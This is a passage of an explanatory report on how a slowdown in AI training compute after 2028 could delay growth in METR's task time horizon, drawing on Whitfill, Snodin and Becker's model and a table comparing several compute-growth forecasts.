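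Growth in the computing power of the most advanced training systems could slow for the same reason. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that their raw computing power grows about 3.55x a year from GPT-4's system in 2022 to one OpenAI planned to use in 2026, but argues that growth in training compute will slow after 2028.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied what such a slowdown would do to AI progress. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. Their argument has three steps:

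1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute and on how efficient its algorithms are.
2. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute.
3. More compute therefore improves models in both ways, and the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute.

Growth here means logarithmic growth. If a developer's compute grew 2x a year instead of 4x, its logarithmic growth would halve, and a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

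In OpenAI's own spending projection, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. One forecast based on this projection is that a model that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, if operations per dollar keep improving as they did from 2018 to 2025. Models that succeed 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend, because more of the remaining progress would happen after the slowdown.

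Whitfill and colleagues tested their theory by comparing models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with training compute at roughly the same rate in both families, as the theory predicts, but the gains became smaller for the largest models. Two families are too few to settle the question.

The theory also assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. If AI systems could do much of the research and find better methods without more experiments, progress could continue even if growth in compute slowed. METR has found a doubling time shorter than the seven months that Whitfill and colleagues used, so the ratio between the two growth rates may already have changed.

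It is too early to test the spending projection, because the slowdown it predicts comes after 2028. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute spending is currently growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic.

This table compares what each forecast assumes:

| Forecast | Hardware | Spending or production | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current sales trend, to 2028 | 1.4x a year per dollar | Chip spending grows 1.8x a year | 2.5x a year |
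| Dean, to 2027 | 1.35x a year per unit of silicon | Chip production grows 1.65x a year | 2.25x a year |
| Epoch AI's compute-crunch analysis | Past trends continue | No explicit limit on spending | 3.4x a year |
| Analysts' capex forecasts, to 2028 | 1.4x a year per dollar | Spending levels off from 2027 | 2x a year on average |
| Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI only | Past gains per dollar continue | OpenAI's spending grows more slowly after about 2028 | Slower after 2028 |

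All five assume that hardware keeps improving at about its past rate, so they differ mainly on spending and production. That assumption could be wrong. If higher memory prices cancelled out every improvement in chips through 2028, the capex that analysts expect would buy less than half as much new compute, and the stock would reach about 115 million H100e instead of 225 million.
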